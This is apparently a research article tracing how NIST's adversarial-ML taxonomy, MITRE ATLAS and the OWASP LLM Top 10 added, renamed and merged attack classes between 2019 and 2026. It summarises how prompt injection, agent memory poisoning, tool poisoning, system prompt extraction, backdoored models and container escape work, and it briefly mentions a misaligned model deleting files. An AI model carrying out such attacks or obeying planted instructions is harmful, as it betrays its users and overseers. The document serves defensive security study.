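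NIST first listed direct injection in March 2023 if a glossary entry in a draft counts, and in January 2024 otherwise. It first listed indirect injection in January 2024, since the draft's glossary does not mention instructions hidden in content that the model retrieves. The draft warns of a similar risk, attacks that change the subject of a conversation "for the unsuspecting user", but doesn't explain how an attacker would do this.

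The 2025 edition changes the heading "Direct Prompt Injection Attacks" to "Direct Prompting Attacks". The new heading is arguably more accurate, because a user who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safety rules is writing a prompt, not injecting text into someone else's. The index still uses "Prompt Injection", so someone comparing only the index entries would miss the change.

Two names in the privacy group of the 2025 index look new, "Compromising connected resources" and "Leaking information from user interactions". They may replace "Information Gathering" and "Unauthorized Disclosure", two labels in the January 2024 figure that are missing from the new index. A typical example of either new entry would be a hidden instruction that makes an assistant send out a user's conversation or files. The earlier section on indirect injection and privacy was already broad enough to include that,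 so refinement is the more likely code, although NIST may have had in mind some mechanism that the older text lacked.

### Abuse becomes misuse

The January 2024 edition added "abuse" as a fourth attacker goal, one that applies only to generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues define an abuse violation as one in which an attacker repurposes a system for their own ends, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. Abuse was a new goal rather than a new mechanism, since an attacker could pursue it through direct or indirect prompt injection.

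The 2025 index changes both the name and the scope of the fourth goal, now "Misuse Violations". Only "Prompt Injection" remains under it. The section on indirect injection no longer has a part on abuse and covers only availability, integrity and privacy. If a criminal hides text in a web page so that a stranger's chatbot passes on a fraudulent link, the attack could count as abuse under the January 2024 edition. In the 2025 edition it has to go under another goal, probably integrity, because misuse now means getting around restrictions on what a system may do.

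NIST's keywords are a misleading guide to when the taxonomy added abuse as a goal. The edition that introduced the goal does not list "abuse" as a keyword, but the 2025 edition, which renamed the goal, does.

### Supply chains and agents

A supply-chain attack reaches an AI system through something its developer got from somebody else, such as a ready-made model. The March 2023 draft covered these attacks briefly under model poisoning, where it mentioned suppliers who add malicious code to a model. The January 2024 edition gave them their own section in the generative chapter. The March 2025 edition made them a top-level category in both halves of the index, with its own identifier. The category's only entry is model poisoning. Across the two revisions, NIST added at most one new supply-chain attack.

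The January 2024 edition had a heading for "deserialization vulnerability", but the 2025 edition does not. Deserialization means turning a stored file back into a working program object, and a malicious model file can run an attacker's code when someone loads it. The supply-chain section in the 2025 edition covers only data poisoning and model poisoning. The removal of the heading doesn't necessarily mean that the attack had stopped working. NIST may have decided that this was a conventional software flaw, which it leaves to other taxonomies, or that model poisoning covered it.

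In January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues listed "Plugins, functions, agents, and other concepts" as one common way of using a language model's output. The 2025 edition has a separate section called "Security of Agents", but it is less than a page long, and the index lists no attack specific to agents. NIST seems to regard agents as a setting in which known attacks, especially indirect injection, can do more damage.

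NIST had grouped plugins and agents as versions of the same thing twenty months before MITRE replaced "Plugin" with "Tool" in the name of its technique. This makes it somewhat more likely that MITRE was only updating its terms.

### The coded table

The table applies the coding rule to the main mechanisms. It leaves out labels that only describe the result of an attack, as well as abuse and misuse, which are goals. "Both halves" refers to the predictive and generative parts of the taxonomy.

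| Attack class | October 2019 draft | March 2023 draft | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Listed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Data poisoning | Listed | Refinement | Kept, in both halves | Kept |
| Model poisoning | Listed as "logic corruption" | Renaming, roughly | Kept | Kept, also under supply chain |
| Backdoor poisoning | Absent | Expansion or refinement | Kept, in both halves | Kept |
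| Energy-latency attack | Absent | Expansion | Kept | Kept |
| Reconstruction | Listed as "inversion" | Renaming | Kept | Kept |
| Membership inference | Listed | Kept, more narrowly defined | Kept, in both halves | Kept |
| Model extraction | Listed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Property inference | Absent | Expansion or refinement | Kept | Kept |
| Training data extraction | In glossary | Renaming ("memorization") | Renaming ("data extraction") | Kept |
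| Direct prompt injection | Absent | In glossary only | Expansion with change of scope | Kept, section renamed |
| Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Absent | Expansion with change of scope | Refinement, or up to two expansions |
| Prompt extraction (theft of the developer's instructions) | Absent | Absent | Expansion with change of scope | Kept |
| Deserialization vulnerability | Absent | Absent, or under model poisoning | Expansion or refinement, with change of scope | No heading |
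| **Low count of expansions** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **High count of expansions** | | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The rule on changes of scope gives January 2024 a count of zero, which looks too strict. Ten months earlier, NIST's own draft had described prompt injection as a recent attack, and the discovery of such attacks was probably one reason NIST widened the scope. The low count is still useful as a record of what the revision would establish without outside evidence, but it doesn't measure how much the field learned in 2023.

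### Method, limits and errata

NIST based its taxonomy on surveys in 2019 and has used a wider literature review since 2023. It disclaims completeness in all four versions. It also excludes unintentional failures from all of them, so a change in how it treats accidents cannot explain any of the additions.

Tabassi and colleagues warn that their references do not assign credit to originators. The later versions do often name the first work on an attack, some of it much older than the taxonomy. They date early instances of evasion to 1988 and the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Even so, the oldest paper NIST cites for an attack gives only a minimum age for it.

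NIST has also posted two notes about errors in the 2025 edition. On 1 April 2025, it replaced the file to update the affiliations of Vassilev and colleagues after corporate acquisitions and institutional renaming, and to improve the text descriptions of the figures. These changes did not affect the taxonomy. On 3 June, it announced an error on page x that it would fix in a future update or revision.

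Page x contains the entire predictive half of the index and the beginning of the generative half. The notice does not explain the error. The thirteen predictive names match those in the January 2024 figure, so a wrong identifier or a misplaced line is more likely than a missing attack. But any count of lines or identifiers from that page, including the one above, is provisional, and a future correction could be mistaken for a revision of the taxonomy.

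### What three intervals can show

The four documents, including drafts, appeared at intervals of about 40, 10 and 15 months. Without the drafts there is only one interval, which isn't enough to estimate a trend, and the three intervals also differ in what changed. In the first, a new team replaced the structure. In the second, NIST widened the scope to include generative AI. In the third, researchers from the American and British government institutes joined the team, and NIST added an index.

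Even the ranking of the intervals depends on the coding. The first interval has the only expansion under the low count, but the second has the most under the high count, although it was the shortest. A graph of either series would mostly reflect how its maker coded generative AI and a few doubtful cases.

The series is more useful for dating when NIST accepted a single class of attack, which doesn't require a count. Indirect prompt injection is absent from the March 2023 edition and has its own section in the January 2024 edition, so NIST accepted it as a separate kind of attack within those ten months. The range for energy-latency attacks is much wider, at more than three years. For attacks already listed in the October 2019 edition, such as membership inference, the series shows only that NIST had accepted them by then.

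## MITRE ATLAS: techniques added from 2020 to 2026

MITRE has released ATLAS several times a year since 2021, with release notes that usually give totals and a data file that gives a creation date for each entry. These records should make changes to ATLAS easier to date than changes to NIST's taxonomy. But the totals, notes and dates don't always agree, and some changes can be found only by comparing all three.

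### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft published with other organizations in October 2020. The data file from MITRE (2026) still gives the collection's creation date as 23 October 2020. By March 2022, MITRE credited contributors from seventeen organizations, including Bosch, NVIDIA and the University of Toronto.

The oldest tactics and the first techniques in the file have a creation date of 13 May 2021, about a month before the ATLAS website opened. MITRE probably set up its new database that day. If so, the creation dates of techniques from the 2020 matrix are nearly seven months later than when they were first listed.

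ATLAS had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies at launch, according to its launch notes of June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics and several techniques came from version 9 of ATT&CK for company networks. Those 14 were all the tactics in that version, according to the ATT&CK release history (MITRE, 2021). ATLAS added two more, one for getting access to a model and one for preparing an attack on it.

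The totals for four releases come from MITRE's notes. Those for November 2025 come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, which attributes its figures to MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of MITRE's data file, gives 16 tactics and 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders' glossary page *MITRE ATLAS* gives 57 case studies. The certification body EC-Council also gives 57 case studies but 170 techniques, probably because it included sub-techniques, which would mean there were about 69 of them.

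| Date | Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 2.0.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| July 2021 | 2.0.1 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 2.2.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 5.0.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The latest release found is version 2026.07, from July 2026, which also has 16 tactics. Its data file has the same overall modification date as the May version, 27 May 2026, so that date doesn't show when MITRE published the July release.

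The table has a large gap between October 2021 and September 2025, during which MITRE lists thirteen updates. ATLAS gained a net 36 techniques and 29 sub-techniques in that period, but the totals at the start and end don't show which updates added them or whether MITRE removed others.

The July 2021 row corrects the year given in the source. MITRE's file of notes for that month has the heading "July 2022", and MITRE (2022) gives version 2.0.1 and the same totals as at launch. The version number shows that the year should be 2021, because 2.0.1 falls between 2.0.0 (June 2021) and 2.2.0 (October 2021). The website versions in the three notes run in the same order. Using the date in the heading would wrongly suggest that ATLAS had not changed for a year.

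The next notes, from MITRE (2021), skip from version 2.0.1 to 2.2.0. The totals changed that October only because MITRE added two case studies, one of a backdoor attack on models in mobile apps and one of an attack that confused the neural networks in antivirus software. MITRE added no technique for either, so its existing techniques were apparently enough to describe both.

### Four tactics that left and came back

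ATLAS had 16 tactics, or attackers' aims, in both June 2021 and July 2026, but their creation dates suggest that MITRE revised the list in between. Only the two tactics that MITRE devised for ATLAS date from 2021. Of the 14 it shares with ATT&CK, ten date from 24 January 2022, "Privilege Escalation" and "Credential Access" from 25 October 2023, "Command and Control" from 11 April 2024 and "Lateral Movement" from 27 October 2025.

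The most likely explanation is that in early 2022 MITRE replaced the tactics it had imported with versions written for AI, but wrote only ten. That would have left ATLAS with 12 tactics, and the total would then have risen to 14, 15 and 16 as MITRE restored the other four.

The dates alone don't prove this, since MITRE could have kept the imported tactics in place and rewritten them later. But two other records support it. The September 2025 notes give a total of 15 tactics, the same number created by then, and MITRE described both tactics and techniques as new when it announced its late 2023 update. The evidence that "Command and Control" was missing is weaker, because it rests on the creation date and on how well the totals fit.

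Under the coding rule, a restored entry keeps its first listing date, so none of the four restored entries counts as a newly recognized aim. Lateral movement, for example, means getting from one compromised system to others, which attackers on ordinary networks have long done. But when MITRE restored the tactic, it added that AI agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user's account.

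Vectra AI reports that the sixteenth tactic, added in November 2025, was "Command and Control". MITRE's file suggests it was "Lateral Movement", which is missing from Vectra AI's table. The table has 15 rows, although Vectra AI says there are 16 tactics.

"Command and Control" also shows that a creation date can fall well before publication. MITRE created the tactic in April 2024, but its website lists no update between March and October of that year. Unless there was a release without notes, users waited about six months for it. For most of the other tactics, the gap seems to have been a few days or weeks.

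ATT&CK, the parent framework of ATLAS, split its "Defense Evasion" tactic in two in April 2026, but ATLAS still had it as a single tactic in July. MITRE had already narrowed the ATLAS version to hiding from security software that uses AI, so there may have been less reason to divide it.

### Generative AI in 2023 and 2024

The first big change in ATLAS's coverage came in late 2023. On 6 November, MITRE (2023) announced that it had worked with Microsoft to add techniques for systems built on large language models. The two tactics restored at that time have creation dates of 25 October.

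The clearest new failure class was prompt injection. One of the case studies behind the update was the ChatGPT plugin leak, which MITRE describes as an indirect prompt injection. ATLAS now has a technique for prompt injection, with separate sub-techniques for direct and indirect injection. The 2021 edition could not have included it under another name, because an entry for altering the input to an image classifier doesn't cover text that a model processes as an instruction. The addition was an expansion, and also a change of scope because MITRE had just extended ATLAS to generative AI.

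PoisonGPT, another of the case studies, is less novel. Researchers altered a finished language model so that it returned false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public library of models. The 2021 case study of mobile apps had already covered backdoors in finished models, but the PoisonGPT researchers applied the attack to a new kind of model and released it where it could reach many more people.

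ATLAS also added techniques that do not depend on an AI system failing. A copy of the catalogue made no later than November 2024 and kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes "Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM", in which a criminal uses a language model to deceive a person. The model may be working correctly, so anyone using ATLAS to trace the history of AI failures has to exclude such entries or count them separately.

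MITRE (2024) highlighted a case study of ShadowRay, a data leak from servers running Ray, a program for managing AI workloads. The attackers exploited vulnerabilities in the software around the models. MITRE says that AI systems are exposed to traditional flaws as well as new ones. The growth of ATLAS therefore partly reflects ordinary computer crime reaching companies that use AI.

Since then MITRE has renamed much of the catalogue without changing what it covers. CIRCL's copy has "Evade ML Model" and "Discover ML Model Ontology", while the current names use "AI" instead of "ML". MITRE probably made the change in April 2025, because eleven of the sixteen tactics were last modified on 9 April that year. It missed a few places. For example, the description of "Persistence" still mentions "modified ML artifacts".

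"Manipulate AI Model" seems to have replaced "Backdoor ML Model", which Vectra AI still lists. The new name may cover slightly more, since a backdoor is only one way to manipulate a model, though the catalogue already included PoisonGPT and similar cases.

### Coding version 5.0.0

Version 5.0.0 is the best release for testing the coding rule on ATLAS because MITRE's notes list every addition by name. It added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them from MITRE's work with Zenity. The table groups those that share a mechanism.

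| New name | What the attacker does | Code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning, with its sub-technique Memory | Plants text in what an agent stores, so that it affects later work | Expansion, or refinement of prompt injection |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | Plants text that affects the rest of one conversation | Refinement of prompt injection |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes an agent's settings so that it keeps serving the attacker | Expansion or refinement |
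| RAG Credential Harvesting | Uses a model to find passwords in the documents it can search | Expansion or refinement, probably with import |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Takes passwords from an agent's settings | Expansion or refinement, probably with import |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Finds out what an agent can do and reach | Expansion or refinement, probably with import |
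| Its sub-techniques Embedded Knowledge, Tool Definitions and Activation Triggers | Finds out one part of that | Refinement |
| Data from AI Services | Collects private data through an AI service | Expansion or refinement, probably with import |
| Its sub-techniques RAG Databases and AI Agent Tools | Collects it from one kind of source | Refinement |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes an agent send data out with its own tools | Refinement of LLM Plugin Compromise |
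| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | Plants an instruction that takes effect when some later event occurs | Refinement of prompt injection |

Context poisoning is the strongest candidate for a new failure class. An ordinary prompt injection ends with the conversation, but a poisoned memory can mislead the agent weeks later, after the malicious web page is gone. A defender also needs a different remedy, since blocking the page won't clean the memory. MITRE treats the two as different steps in *AI Agent*, a later entry on hijacked agents, where an attacker may use prompt injection to change an agent's behaviour and context poisoning to keep control of it. The argument against a new class is that the planted text usually arrives by prompt injection, which ATLAS had already listed for two years, but the case for one seems somewhat better.

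The four probable imports resemble long-standing ATT&CK techniques for finding passwords in files, collecting documents from internal repositories and learning how a system is set up. Resemblance alone does not meet the coding rule, which requires a cross-reference or shared text. The right place to check each case is MITRE's data file, which has a field for the matching ATT&CK technique.

Exfiltration by tool is the easiest technique to classify because the catalogue already contained an example, the 2023 leak through a ChatGPT plugin. An agent that emails its owner's files to a stranger similarly leaks data through a tool.

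The remaining case is the change of name from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE's notes list it under updated techniques, so MITRE regarded it as the same technique, which favours coding the change as a renaming. But the new name is broader, and MITRE gives no reason for the change, so it belongs among the doubtful cases.

How many new failure classes did the release add? It depends heavily on the rule:

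| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Names not in the previous edition, including the renamed technique | 16 |
| Entries that MITRE lists as new | 15 |
| New techniques, without sub-techniques | 7 |
| High count under the coding rule | 7 |
| High count without the four probable imports | 3 |
| The same, counting only attacks in which the AI system itself misbehaves | 2 |
| Low count under the coding rule | 0 |

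The high count and the number of new techniques are both seven only by coincidence. The high count omits exfiltration by tool, which is new, and includes a technique that was only renamed. The next reduction, from three to two, excludes "Modify AI Agent Configuration" because an agent that follows its altered settings is doing what it should.

The low count is zero because no addition is a clear expansion. That seems too strict an estimate of what people had learned, as it did for NIST's January 2024 edition. The release probably added one or two failure classes, and most of its 15 entries seem to describe how familiar attacks work against agents. Those descriptions are useful to security teams, which need to know where an agent's passwords are stored.

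Vectra AI dates the Zenity release to October 2025, but MITRE's notes date it to September. Vectra AI also counts 14 agent techniques in the release, which might be right if it left out the new form of prompt injection because that technique's name does not mention agents.

### The 84 techniques of November 2025

Vectra AI counts 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, 18 more than MITRE counted two months earlier. Vectra AI also says that MITRE added 18 techniques in that release, but that number may only be the difference between the two totals.

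Several other pages repeat the figure of 84, which makes it look better supported than it is. One reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, warns that its counts come mainly from Vectra AI, not MITRE. A companion page, *MITRE Corporation*, gives the same totals for early 2026. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* assigns them to version 5.4.0 (February 2026), although MITRE had added techniques by then. All of these counts could come from a single reading of the changelog.

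MITRE's numbering of its case studies is also consistent with a total of 42 in early November. The numbers start at CS0000, so the two case studies that MITRE added in October 2021, which brought the total to 15, are CS0013 and CS0014. If MITRE has withdrawn none, a release with 42 case studies should end at CS0041. The next number, CS0042, belongs to SesameOp, a case in which attackers hid their commands in the traffic of an AI service. Vectra AI dates it to late 2025 and *MITRE Corporation* to January 2026, and either date fits that total.

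The technique numbers also fit Vectra AI's count of 84. Vectra AI links SesameOp to technique 96, "AI Service API", and the highest known number is 112. If 112 was the last technique in the May 2026 release, and MITRE assigns numbers in order and withdrew none in between, then 16 of the 101 techniques in May came after "AI Service API". ATLAS would therefore have had 85 techniques once that one was added. If the total had been 66 at that point, MITRE would have had to add 35 techniques since then using only 16 numbers.

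The count of 84 techniques is very probably correct for version 5.1.0, because Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records a change to MITRE's data at the right time, on 7 November 2025. However, the count comes from a vendor's report of MITRE's changelog, and it was out of date by February 2026. Any source that gives 66 as the total for 2026 is using the count from September 2025.

### OpenClaw and the additions of 2026

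On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps and looked for "chokepoint techniques", which attackers depend on. Blocking one can stop several attacks.

According to *MITRE Corporation*, the investigation led to seven new techniques and a case study, CS0050. The case number is plausible, since it falls between the 42 case studies of November and the 57 of May. The count of seven techniques is less certain, because the same page still gives its total as 84 after adding them. Even if seven is right, a single product prompted all of them, so they may well describe only one or two new kinds of failure.

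Vectra AI names two techniques from version 5.4.0, released the same month. "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" covers offering a malicious tool to other people's agents. "Escape to Host" was most likely imported from ATT&CK, which has a technique of the same name for breaking out of a container, an isolated environment in which a program runs.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, reproduces the definitions of several more recent ATLAS techniques. It gives no dates, but their numbers, from 101 to 112, suggest that MITRE added them after "AI Service API". They are a mixed group:

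- MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers making an agent delete files. Its second sentence is the ATT&CK definition of "Data Destruction", so this is an import that meets the test of shared text.
- MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* covers publishing a harmless component, waiting until people rely on it and then sending out a malicious update. MITRE describes it as leading to "AI Supply Chain Compromise", an existing technique, so it is a refinement.
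- MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* covers attackers who have a language model write their commands. MITRE's example is APT28, a hacking group, whose LAMEHUG malware used a model hosted on Hugging Face. The model did what it was asked to do.
- MITRE's *Machine Compromise* covers taking over a computer through an agent or a model file on it. This is the result of an attack, and the attacker could get there in several ways that ATLAS already listed.

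"AI Service API" is also hard to call an AI failure. According to MITRE's *AI Service API*, the attacker's commands are hard to spot because they look like normal use of the service. "AI Agent" covers a similar purpose, secretly controlling a victim's computer, but here the agent does go wrong, since it fetches and carries out a stranger's commands. Its definition combines prompt injection, context poisoning and tools, all of which ATLAS already had, so it is a refinement, or at most a doubtful case.

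MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* is the hardest entry to code. The attacker tampers with a tool an agent already uses, for example by rewriting the description the agent reads or by hiding extra code in the tool. A rewritten description is arguably indirect prompt injection, and hidden code is arguably a supply-chain attack. Under the coding rule, an entry is a merger when its cases fit two older entries, but MITRE kept both older entries. "Overlap" would be a better word, but the rule has no code for it.

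Judging from a sample of the new techniques, the 2026 additions include few clear expansions, perhaps none, though the techniques outside the sample could include something more original.

### Monthly releases

MITRE lists updates to ATLAS in 18 months up to October 2025, with three in 2021, three in 2022, four in 2023, three in 2024 and five in 2025. Some months had more than one version, and Ecosyste.ms lists 29 tagged versions by April 2026.

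Releases became more frequent before MITRE announced the monthly schedule. According to vendors' dates, version 5.1.0 came out in November 2025, 5.3.0 in January 2026 and 5.4.0 in February. Version names then changed from numbers to dates, such as 2026.05. Cunningham and Dotter describe the monthly schedule as a way to deliver updates faster. They also report that MITRE produced its first "Rapid Response Report", a quicker kind of investigation for major AI security incidents. The project behind these changes started in 2024 and also contributed more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations (defensive measures).

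More frequent releases make each listing date more precise. Under the old schedule, a technique that was ready in April could wait until October, as "Command and Control" seems to have done. Under the monthly schedule, it should wait a few weeks at most. But editors who publish every month are also more likely to list a technique early and rework it later. Comparing each release with the previous one would then show an addition, a renaming and perhaps a merger, where a yearly comparison would show only one new entry.

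### Removed and merged techniques

The notes for version 5.0.0 list new and updated techniques but no removed ones. If the notes are complete, MITRE removed nothing in that release, and the previous version had 59 techniques and 38 sub-techniques. ATT&CK labels withdrawn entries as revoked or deprecated. The entries at the beginning of ATLAS's data file have fields for dates, maturity and the kinds of system affected, but none for whether an entry has been withdrawn.

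The numbering contains some traces of revision. AICSR's summary names 25 techniques, apparently in numerical order, from number 0 to number 31, "Erode AI Model Integrity", which leaves seven numbers in that range unused. The whole catalogue's numbers run from 0 to 112, enough for 113 techniques, twelve more than the May release contained.

Some of the missing numbers may belong to techniques that MITRE withdrew or merged into others. MITRE may also have assigned numbers to drafts it never published, or turned techniques into sub-techniques with different numbers. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the early data files with later ones and reading the text of each entry that disappeared.

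A removal can also leave no gap in the numbering. At least three of the sixteen tactics were absent from ATLAS for a time, but MITRE gave them new numbers when they returned, so the tactics are numbered consecutively from 0 to 15. The same could have happened to the techniques that MITRE imported from ATT&CK in 2021, if it dropped them in early 2022 and later wrote its own versions. Those techniques would now have creation dates several years after ATLAS first listed them, which would make them look like additions.

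## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications: changes in a list of fixed length

ATLAS grows whenever MITRE adds a technique. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications always has ten categories, so OWASP can add one only by dropping another or merging two. A revision can change only the choice of categories, their definitions and their order, so the total doesn't reflect how many new risks were recognized.

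The identifiers are also unreliable for matching entries across versions, because each one is only a position on the list. Five different risks have been listed seventh: inadequate AI alignment, Data Leakage, Insecure Plugin Design, System Prompt Leakage and Misinformation. A program that matched entries by number would treat them as one entry that OWASP kept renaming.

### The drafts of 2023

Steve Wilson, the project's founder, wrote version 0.1 alone over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* (2023). In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his book, Wilson recalls using ChatGPT to summarize research papers and blog posts. He then gave it a few examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked for a similar list for language models. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who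 wrote the first web list in 2001, without telling him that ChatGPT had produced most of it, and Williams responded encouragingly.

ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* lists the ten categories in the first draft: prompt injection, data leakage, inadequate sandboxing (poor isolation of the model from other systems), unauthorized code execution, server-side request forgery (tricking a server into sending requests for the attacker), overreliance on generated content, inadequate AI alignment, insufficient access controls, improper error handling and training data poisoning. Several of these are familiar web application flaws. If this was the list that ChatGPT drafted, it probably included them because of the examples Wilson gave it.

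The project's new members soon replaced much of the draft. In version 0.5, dated 1 July 2023, OWASP (2023) listed Prompt Injections, Insecure Output Handling, Training Data Poisoning, Denial of Service, Supply Chain, Permission Issues, Data Leakage, Excessive Agency, Overreliance and Insecure Plugins. In its announcement, OWASP (2023) said it had kept half of the original entries and described the rest of the new list as "brand new additions". OWASP's website dates the announcement 4 May, which can't be right because the announcement describes the project as five weeks old and the OWASP foundation approved the project only in May.

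Four of the original categories clearly survived, and the fifth was probably "insufficient access controls", which resembles Permission Issues. Two others, unauthorized code execution and server-side request forgery, survived under a different description. Both can happen when an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it, and version 0.5 lists them as consequences of Insecure Output Handling. Under the coding rule, that entry is therefore a merger, although OWASP counted it as new.

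Sandboxing and error handling no longer had their own entries on the list, but some of their content remained. In version 1.1, released in October 2023, OWASP (2023) mentioned inadequate sandboxing as one way for unsafe data to get into a model's training. It also described an attacker who studies a plugin's error messages to learn about the system behind it.

The draft included Inadequate AI Alignment, defined as a mismatch between a model's objectives and behaviour and its intended use. OWASP had removed the entry by 1 July, and its announcement gives no reason. Excessive Agency, added in the same revision, covers much of the same ground. Version 1.1 defines it as the flaw that lets a model take damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". This would cover a misaligned model that deletes a customer's files, but not one that subtly manipulates the people it talks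 to. The nearest entry for manipulation is Overreliance, but that is mainly about people trusting false or unsuitable output.

OWASP may have decided that an alignment category was of little use to its readers. A developer who builds an application on another company's model usually can't change the model's objectives but can deny it permission to delete files. One person's draft included the category for about two months at most, so its addition and removal aren't good evidence of what specialists thought.

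*OWASP Top 10 for LLM* (Chopskie, 2023), published on 12 July, mislabels the ten categories of version 0.1 as version 0.5. OWASP's expert group dropped alignment in its first revision, but anyone relying on the article would conclude that the group had considered alignment and kept it until just before the final version.

### Ten places

The next revision shows most clearly how the limit works. For version 0.9, later in July 2023, OWASP (2023) merged two vulnerabilities and added another that had "just missed" version 0.5. A comparison of the lists shows that Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins became Insecure Plugin Design, and that Model Theft took the freed place.

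OWASP's experts already knew about model theft when they published version 0.5. In that draft's entry on supply chains, they advised developers to watch for "extraction queries", which attackers send to copy a model. NIST had listed model extraction in 2019. The July listing date for Model Theft therefore records when a place on the list became available.

Contributors to the first edition described 43 threats, and OWASP reduced these to ten through several rounds of voting. Some of the other 33 may have overlapped with the chosen ten or become examples within them. But somebody had recognized each one clearly enough to describe it, and a reader of the finished list can't tell which they were.

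OWASP published version 1.0 on 1 August 2023, according to its slides (OWASP, 2023), and version 1.1 on 16 October. Version 1.1 has the same category names and order as version 0.9, but at least one definition changed. The drafts defined Insecure Output Handling as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability", which made the second entry a special case of the first. Version 1.1 defines it as a failure to check a model's output, whatever caused that output, and explains how it differs from Overreliance and Excessive Agency. This is decent evidence that OWASP had come to see it as a separate class, a change that readers would miss if they compared only the names.

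Two sources refer to a 2024 list, but it seems to be the 2023 list under a new name, so it shouldn't count as another revision. AICSR's *OWASP LLM*, a copy of OWASP's page, includes a document called "LLM Top 10 for LLMs 2024", dated 11 April of that year. HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* compares the 2025 list with one it labels "2024", whose first five categories are the same as those of version 1.1, in the same order.

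### The 2025 edition

OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition on 17 November 2024, so the edition's year label is slightly too late, unlike the label of NIST's 2023 edition, which is slightly too early. Dating the new entries from the start of 2025 would add more than a month to every delay.

The revision reduced the ten old categories to eight, which left room for two new ones. OWASP merged Model Denial of Service and Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and distributed Insecure Plugin Design among other entries. The two new categories are System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

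The Cyber Panel (2025) counts five new categories, but OWASP had listed one of them, Excessive Agency, eighth, under the same name, since version 0.5. Two others, Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption, largely continue Overreliance and Model Denial of Service, so only the remaining two could extend the list to new risks.

System Prompt Leakage covers the theft of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. OWASP had already described this risk in version 0.9, which defined direct prompt injection as overwriting or revealing the system prompt. Version 1.1 added a scenario in which an attacker tells a model to ignore its instructions and repeat them, then uses the stolen text to plan subtler attacks. The new category therefore refines the earlier prompt injection entry. NIST had also listed prompt extraction separately ten months before OWASP did.

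It is harder to tell whether Vector and Embedding Weaknesses is a newly recognized risk. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. Retrieval-augmented generation often searches by comparing embeddings stored in a vector database. Version 1.1 already describes two attacks on such systems, in separate entries. Under Training Data Poisoning, an attacker plants false documents among the material that will become embeddings. Under Insecure Plugin Design, an attacker changes the database name in a request and reads someone else's embeddings.

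Judging by those two attacks, the new category seems to regroup old material by the component under attack, but it may also cover attacks that neither old entry described. If it includes reconstructing a confidential document from its embedding, for example, the closest old entry would be Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is about what a model reveals in its output. The category therefore belongs only in the high count of expansions.

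One way to steal a model is to send it a very large number of questions and train a copy on the answers. A limit on each user's queries would hinder both this attack and attempts to overload the system, so it makes some sense to cover theft and overload in one entry.

The merger doesn't cover all of Model Theft, though. Version 1.1 also included a disgruntled employee who leaks the model and an intruder who gets it from a badly configured server, and neither needs to consume many resources. Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security* reports that "related concerns" moved to Unbounded Consumption, while Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that OWASP dropped model theft. Each is partly right. OWASP moved theft by query into Unbounded Consumption and probably removed theft by an insider, perhaps because it is an ordinary security problem that other OWASP guidance can handle.

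Pillar Security also reports that parts of Insecure Plugin Design moved to Excessive Agency. The two entries had overlapped from the start. Version 1.1 listed, as an example of Excessive Agency, a plugin that was meant to run one command but could be made to run others. It placed a plugin that accepted raw database commands under Insecure Plugin Design. Some plugin flaws also fit the entry on output handling, because the plugin's input is the model's output.

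The OWASP list makes it look more likely that MITRE's change from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" was simply a change of vocabulary. OWASP removed "plugin" from its category names ten months before MITRE did. Its advice on Excessive Agency used "plugins/tools" as early as October 2023, which suggests that people in the field treated the words as near-synonyms well before the rename.

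The other changes mostly adjusted the scope of existing entries. Overreliance became Misinformation, which shifted the name's emphasis from the person who trusts a false answer to the answer itself. Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning, although version 1.1 already included a scenario under supply chains in which a ready-made model was poisoned. Insecure Output Handling became Improper Output Handling.

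OWASP attributed the revision to a better understanding of existing risks and of how people use language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. That explanation fits the coding well, since comparing the text gives at most one new category, though comparing names alone would suggest at least six.

### The 2026 edition

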